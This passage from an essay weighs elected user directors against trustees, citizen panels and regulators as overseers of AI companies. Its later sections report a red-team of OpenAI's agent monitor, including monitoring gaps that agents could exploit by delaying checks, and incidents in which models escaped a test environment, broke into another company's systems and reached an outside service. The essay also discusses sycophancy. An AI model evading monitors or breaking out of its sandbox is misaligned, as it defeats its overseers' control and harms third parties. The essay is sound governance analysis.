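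Workers have several advantages over technology users, though. They know the business from the inside and can check a manager's claims with colleagues. Their wages depend on the business, so they have good reason to follow what their directors do. They often have a union to advise them, and they can strike. Most users of a technology don't know one another and spend little time thinking about how the organisation behind it is run. Wikipedia's editors are more like workers, since the Wikimedia Foundation depends on their labour. Their protests have been more effective than the trustees they elect.

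These advantages suggest that a user director with a similar share of the seats would have even less effect than a worker director. The main counterargument is that workers already had other ways to influence their employers, so a board seat may have added little. Users often have no union or collective agreement, so a seat could be their only formal source of influence. Users can usually leave a platform more easily than employees can change jobs, but this is less true of someone whose research depends on a model they trained on Transkribus and can't take elsewhere.

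## What this implies for user seats overseeing AI model behaviour

Members of READ-COOP can buy a share and vote on the AI service they use, but users of ChatGPT and Claude can't vote for anyone who oversees those models, including the board members of OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees of the two companies write the rules for how each model should respond, which OpenAI publishes as its Model Spec and Anthropic as a constitution for Claude.

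### Who oversees the models now

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices at both organisations. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

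The OpenAI Foundation's directors also choose one another. In 2026 the Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial firm BNY, would join both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring the year before, objected that both men's companies are prominent OpenAI customers. Leaders of large customers have therefore joined the boards, though nobody elected them to represent other users.

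The coalition also complained that almost the same people sat on both boards, which left directors overseeing themselves. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its own board and safety committee. Like Kolter, Christiano is only an observer on the company's board.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove members of the company's board. They have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic says that directors appointed by the Trust now form a majority of the board. Anthropic also says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Tino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and has already left to work for Anthropic, so the separation between the Trust and the company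 is not very firm.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and that several of its suppliers bought some. But buying shares gives users little influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Trust still elects most directors, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

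### Proposals for outside seats

The most ambitious proposal comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator. His press release of 18 June 2026, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a one-time tax that would take 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies. A seven-member commission would manage the stock and use the shareholder votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

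The release mentions voting shares but not board seats, which Sanders has promised elsewhere. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes him on "an equal representation on each company's board". In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he said the public would have "50% representation" at every major AI company.

A public fund that holds half of a company's stock may not get half of the votes. At Anthropic, everyone except the founders shares 49.9% of the general votes. If those votes were divided in proportion to stock, a fund with half of the stock would have about a quarter of all general votes, and the Trust would still elect most of the board. To give the public equal representation, the law would have to override the company's share classes as well as take its stock.

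These seats would belong to the American public through its government, not to users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, more than three times the US population, so most of them could not vote even for the politicians who would choose the commission. Americans who never use AI would have as much say as those who use it all day.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes a stakeholder council whose changing membership would include experts and members of the public. The council could hold a seat on the company's board or work under contract, like Meta's Oversight Board of appointed experts. Its decisions might or might not bind the company. *Shared Code* also calls for a "significant voice for workers and users", but it does not propose that users elect anyone.

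*Shared Code* argues for a board seat by citing the "great success" of worker directors in Germany and their effect on investment. The German evidence is weaker than this suggests, because wages did not change and it is uncertain whether investment rose.

OpenAI also set up a Nonprofit Commission in 2025 to advise on its charitable work. It later cited the commission's recommendations and a $50 million grant fund as a basis for the Foundation's giving. The recommendations may have influenced the Foundation's grants, but its directors still choose its board members.

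| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseers | Do users vote? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI now | The Foundation's directors | No |
| Anthropic now | Mostly the Trust, whose trustees choose their successors | No |
| Sanders's bill | The president and the Senate, from a list by Congress | Only as American voters |
| *Shared Code* | Left open; the council would include members of the public | No election proposed |

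A binding user election would therefore go further than any of these plans in one respect, by letting users choose and replace an overseer.

### The objection to directors who can override investors

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticise both AI companies for letting self-appointed "guardians" decide how much profit to give up for a public mission. They think such guardians may do too much for the mission, as well as too little by giving in to investors, which is what critics usually expect. The guardians answer to nobody, and benefiting humanity is too vague a goal for anyone to reward them for pursuing it well. They can therefore harm both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

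Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created a board whose directors choose their own successors and have the power to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the directors and Unilever settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever let the distributor sell the ice cream indefinitely, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

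Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, at least partly because they thought OpenAI's safety mission required it. Altman soon returned, all but one of the original directors left, and several safety-minded researchers eventually founded competing companies.

Two cases are not enough to show how often such boards fail, and one of the boards worked for two decades. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, directors who can make a costly decision but can't make the organisation carry it out could plausibly damage both the business and their cause.

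Electing directors would answer part of this objection, since voters could remove someone who had done harm. But elections would not protect investors, and users may want something other than the company's mission. They might vote for lower prices or fewer refusals even if safety suffered. A user director with one vote among ten couldn't override anybody, so Fried and Reiter's objection becomes serious only if the seat comes with a veto or users elect a large share of the board. A seat is also most likely to change decisions under those conditions.

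Fried and Reiter raise another problem that would apply to any overseer. If the directors of one AI company give up a profitable but risky product, a competitor can sell it. Users might win a safer ChatGPT and then see another company release the rejected feature.

### How many votes would win a seat

Suppose 1% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users registered to vote, and 20% of those voted for two directors under STV:

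1,200,000,000 × 1% = 12,000,000 people on the roll

12,000,000 × 20% = 2,400,000 votes

floor(2,400,000 / (2 + 1)) + 1 = 800,001 votes

That is about 6.7% of the roll but 0.07% of weekly users. Wikimedia's quota in 2022 was 2.9% of the roll, so winning a ChatGPT seat would take a larger share of eligible voters and about 400 times as many votes.

The assumption about registration may be optimistic. If ChatGPT's users voted at the rate of Facebook's last policy vote, about 800,000 would take part, and the votes of about 268,000 of them could win a seat.

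A national political party, a government or an entertainer with tens of millions of followers could plausibly deliver several hundred thousand votes, though a hundred employees of an outsourcing firm would make no difference to an election of this size. In 2000, China's total registrations for ICANN's election rose by more than 28,000 in a week. Far fewer people were online then and each voter had to wait for a letter, whereas an AI company's users could register in minutes.

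Such a campaign wouldn't necessarily be capture. Teachers or blind people who rely on ChatGPT might organise to elect someone who understands their needs, and STV would give them a seat if they had enough votes. But the other 99.93% of users might have very little in common with them, and most would not know the election had happened.

OpenAI would also have to decide who counts as a user. It could give a vote to everyone with a free account, or only to subscribers, who have a stronger reason to care about the product but also tend to have more money than many other users. It would also have to decide whether to include employees who use their employer's account and people who use a model through another company's app without knowing that OpenAI made the model. Each choice changes the electorate by millions of people, so the company should not make these choices alone.

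Two seats could not represent every part of the world. Reserving a seat for each region, as ICANN did, would make some votes count for far more than others. In a single worldwide election, candidates from countries with many registered users would have a large advantage.

### Fake accounts and advice from the model

Fake votes could easily decide the last seat even if they fell well short of a quota. If 5% of the 2.4 million ballots were fake and all ranked the same candidate first, that candidate would start with 120,000 fake votes, or 15% of a quota. AI agents can also do the repetitive work of opening accounts and using them in a way that looks normal.

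A company can use payment records, login history and telephone numbers to find suspicious accounts. Identity documents would be more reliable, but collecting them from 12 million people would create a large store of private data and exclude people without papers. If company staff decide which accounts to reject, they choose who can vote against their employer's policies. An outside election administrator could decide instead, publish the number of rejected accounts and let people appeal.

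AI companies have a way to influence voters that none of the other organisations had, since many voters would probably ask the company's own model about the candidates. Japanese employers had to email their voting instructions in 2000, but a chatbot could influence people in conversations they started themselves.

Even a slight influence from the model's answers could decide a close contest for the last seat. If they changed the first choice of one voter in a hundred, 24,000 of 2.4 million votes would change. Most voters would know nothing about the candidates for an AI company's board, so they might be easier to influence than people choosing between familiar political parties.

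This could happen without the company intending it. A model might describe a critic of its maker as extreme because of something in its training, and each voter would see only their own conversation. As a safeguard, the model could link to the candidates' own statements and decline to recommend anyone. An outside auditor could then put thousands of election questions to the model during the campaign and publish the answers.

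### What a director would need to see

Users who see ChatGPT's answers still can't see what AI agents do inside OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how much access it took to check this. Two researchers, one each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for signs that they are acting against the company's intentions. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

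*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers estimated between 75% and 94% of the work by agents using OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. From May to July, the monitor missed about 10% of the eligible activity of OpenAI's coding agents because it skipped the moments when an agent condensed its memory. It also ran only when an agent handed control back to a person, so an agent could have delayed the check by continuing to work. The researchers could not determine whether any agent had done so.

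A director who had read only that OpenAI monitors its agents would have missed all this. The useful questions are what share of activity the monitor covers, what it skips, and who has tried to defeat it. Two specialists took three weeks to answer them. A volunteer with another job could not spare that time, even with the right skills.

OpenAI controlled the conditions of the test. The researchers worked on its devices and had an escort on site, and the company removed details of one serious weakness from the published account because they could help someone exploit it. But a director should be able to read what the public can't, including the full 61-page report that went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they have not checked. A director could require a second test before accepting that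 assurance.

Anthropic allowed a similar three-week test earlier in the year. METR (2026) reported several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Both companies deserve some credit for letting outsiders in, but they did so by choice and could set the terms.

OpenAI explained its current internal controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, may review decisions at each stage from training to release, while the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has oversight, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the advisory group decides if people disagree. A user director would therefore depend on employees to learn of an incident and on other employees to make it public.

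The board committee may have the same trouble. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The coalition Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing on 7 July. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

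Some incidents happen too fast for any board to supervise. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a fault in OpenAI's network. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, 日本時事新聞 reports. Directors can ask afterwards why stopping the work took so long, and whether staff have authority to act sooner.

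OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week after that incident, proposes safety cases, which would suit a director better than raw logs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a risk is under control. OpenAI wrote that the industry is entering an era in which developers should have to produce such documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. An elected director could read a safety case and the strongest criticism of it, then ask why staff thought the evidence was sufficient. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, so early ones may leave out a lot.

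### Decisions that users understand and decisions that fall on others

Users know things about a model that its makers may not. They notice when its tone becomes irritating, when it refuses a reasonable medical question, or when a new default setting ruins the way they work. They also know what they lose when a company withdraws a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. As at Wikimedia, protest succeeded without a board seat, though a user director might have warned OpenAI.

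Users' preferences can mislead even on model behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it a few days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that users in trials had seemed to like the update, while some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. People may enjoy a single flattering answer and still not want an adviser that always agrees with them. An elected director with time to think might represent that second preference better than a count of clicks.

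Other decisions mainly affect people outside the electorate. The July break-in harmed Hugging Face whether or not its employees used ChatGPT. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims might never have used AI. Users get most of the benefit from an earlier release but bear only part of the risk, so their directors would have a reason to favour releasing models sooner.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, September 2026) shows the difficulty of user oversight. Users couldn't judge tests they couldn't see, and many would presumably have liked the new model. A user director could usefully ask whether the tests were fair, but a vote by users is a poor reason to overrule a finding that a model is unsafe.

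A model's refusal to explain the side effects of a common medicine mostly harms the user, while its refusal to help with an attack on a computer network protects other people. A user seat could therefore have real authority over tone, defaults, notice of withdrawals and refusals that protect only the user. On dangerous capabilities and release, it would be safer to let the seat's holder ask for more evidence or a delay, but not force a release.

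### Panels, trustees and regulators

Unlike the alternatives, an elected director is not chosen by the company, which also can't quietly decline to reappoint them. Voters can remove a director against the board's wishes, as REI's members did in 2025. A director who won office by criticising the company also has a reason to look for what others have missed. But elections favour organised groups and well-known names, and nobody has run a binding election at the scale of a large AI company.

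A randomly selected panel involves no campaigns, so no group can gain seats by recruiting supporters. The organisers can draw members from the whole population, including people who don't use AI, and the members have time to hear evidence before they decide. *Shared Code* cites Belgium's permanent citizens' council as an effective and popular example.

The best recent evidence from an AI company comes from a consultation that did not use a properly random sample. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge model responses, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed some of the rules where the two differed. The consultation affected a decision more clearly than any elected Wikimedia trustee did in the disputes since 2020. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to accept. A panel that meets once also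 can't check whether the company keeps its promises, so a standing panel would work better for oversight.

Appointed trustees can bring knowledge that an election might not produce. A background in AI safety like Christiano's would help anyone reading a report on agent monitoring, but it wouldn't necessarily win 800,001 votes. Trustees can also act against commercial pressure. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony and notes that nobody has disclosed when or why the committee acted.

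These delays are stronger evidence of a changed decision than most of what is recorded about elected directors, although the account comes from the committee's own chair. They also show that a board committee can influence an AI company if it has a defined power at the right moment. The weakness of appointment is that when trustees do nothing, users and the public can't replace them and may never learn that the trustees had a chance to act.

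Outside regulators have the strongest claim to speak for people who don't use AI. They can also bind every company at once, which reduces the risk that a careful company loses business to a careless one. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain identifies the most important as a rule that directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. The safety committee's power to halt a release comes from the same agreements.

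Regulators still have to rely on companies for information, and a legal duty may cover less than a voluntary promise. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it would comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain says that breaking this framework could bring penalties, but that the framework applies largely to models released outside the company. OpenAI's older voluntary framework also covers models that only its staff use. An internal research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in, so the enforceable framework may be weakest for that kind of incident.

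These methods suit different decisions. A regulator is best suited to set limits on dangerous capabilities because those affect everyone. A randomly selected panel could recommend how a model should handle a divisive subject, and trustees with technical knowledge could review evidence before a release. An elected user director would be most useful for questions about the product, and for asking to see papers that the others hadn't thought to request.

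### The powers a user seat would need

A user seat would have to be on a board with legal authority. At The Drivers Cooperative, elected drivers on an advisory board complained about the accounts but could do nothing when the legal board disagreed. At OpenAI, the obvious places for a seat are the Foundation's board and its safety committee, because the Foundation can replace every director of the company. At Anthropic, users could elect a company director or a member of the Trust, but a trustee would have less protection if the founders and employees can overrule the Trust.

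The founding documents should make the election binding and require the voters' consent to abolish the seat. ICANN's vote in 2000 was binding, but the rest of the board could still abolish the seats. The documents should also require an outside administrator to hold the next election on a fixed date. Directors at The Drivers Cooperative extended their own terms, and those at The Document Foundation stayed past theirs without an election.

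Someone other than the sitting board should decide who may stand, given the exclusions at Wikimedia and OSI. An independent panel like the one Heilman proposed could do this. It could also supervise the voter roll, which might prevent a dispute like the one over AFRINIC's powers of attorney.

Once elected, the director would need a right to inspect records by a fixed deadline. Auerbach's right to inspect ICANN's records had no deadline, and he had to sue to use it. READ-COOP's four-week limit for answering its members would suit most requests for an AI company's records. An independent referee could rule on requests for documents that contain security flaws or trade secrets. The director should also be able to commission tests like METR's and have a budget for technical advisers whom the company can't veto. ICANN demanded such a veto over Auerbach's advisers.

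The director must be free to explain a dissenting vote in public, within limits that protect genuine secrets. An agreement like OSI's would prevent an AI company's users from knowing whether their director had tried to represent them. To remove the director, the board should have to state a cause and persuade the referee or the voters, which Wikimedia's board did not have to do when it removed Heilman. Otherwise, the board could end an awkward inquiry by dismissing the director who began it.

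None of this would give one director enough votes to change a decision that the rest of the board wanted. ICANN's reformers argued over whether users should have nine seats or six for the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to give users a third of the board, and the German evidence suggests that even a third may change little. A limited power to delay decisions would be easier to accept. For example, the user director could postpone the withdrawal of a model for thirty days, or require the safety committee to answer specific questions before a release. The delay would give users time to organise a protest, and because the board could still go ahead afterwards, investors would face a known and limited cost.
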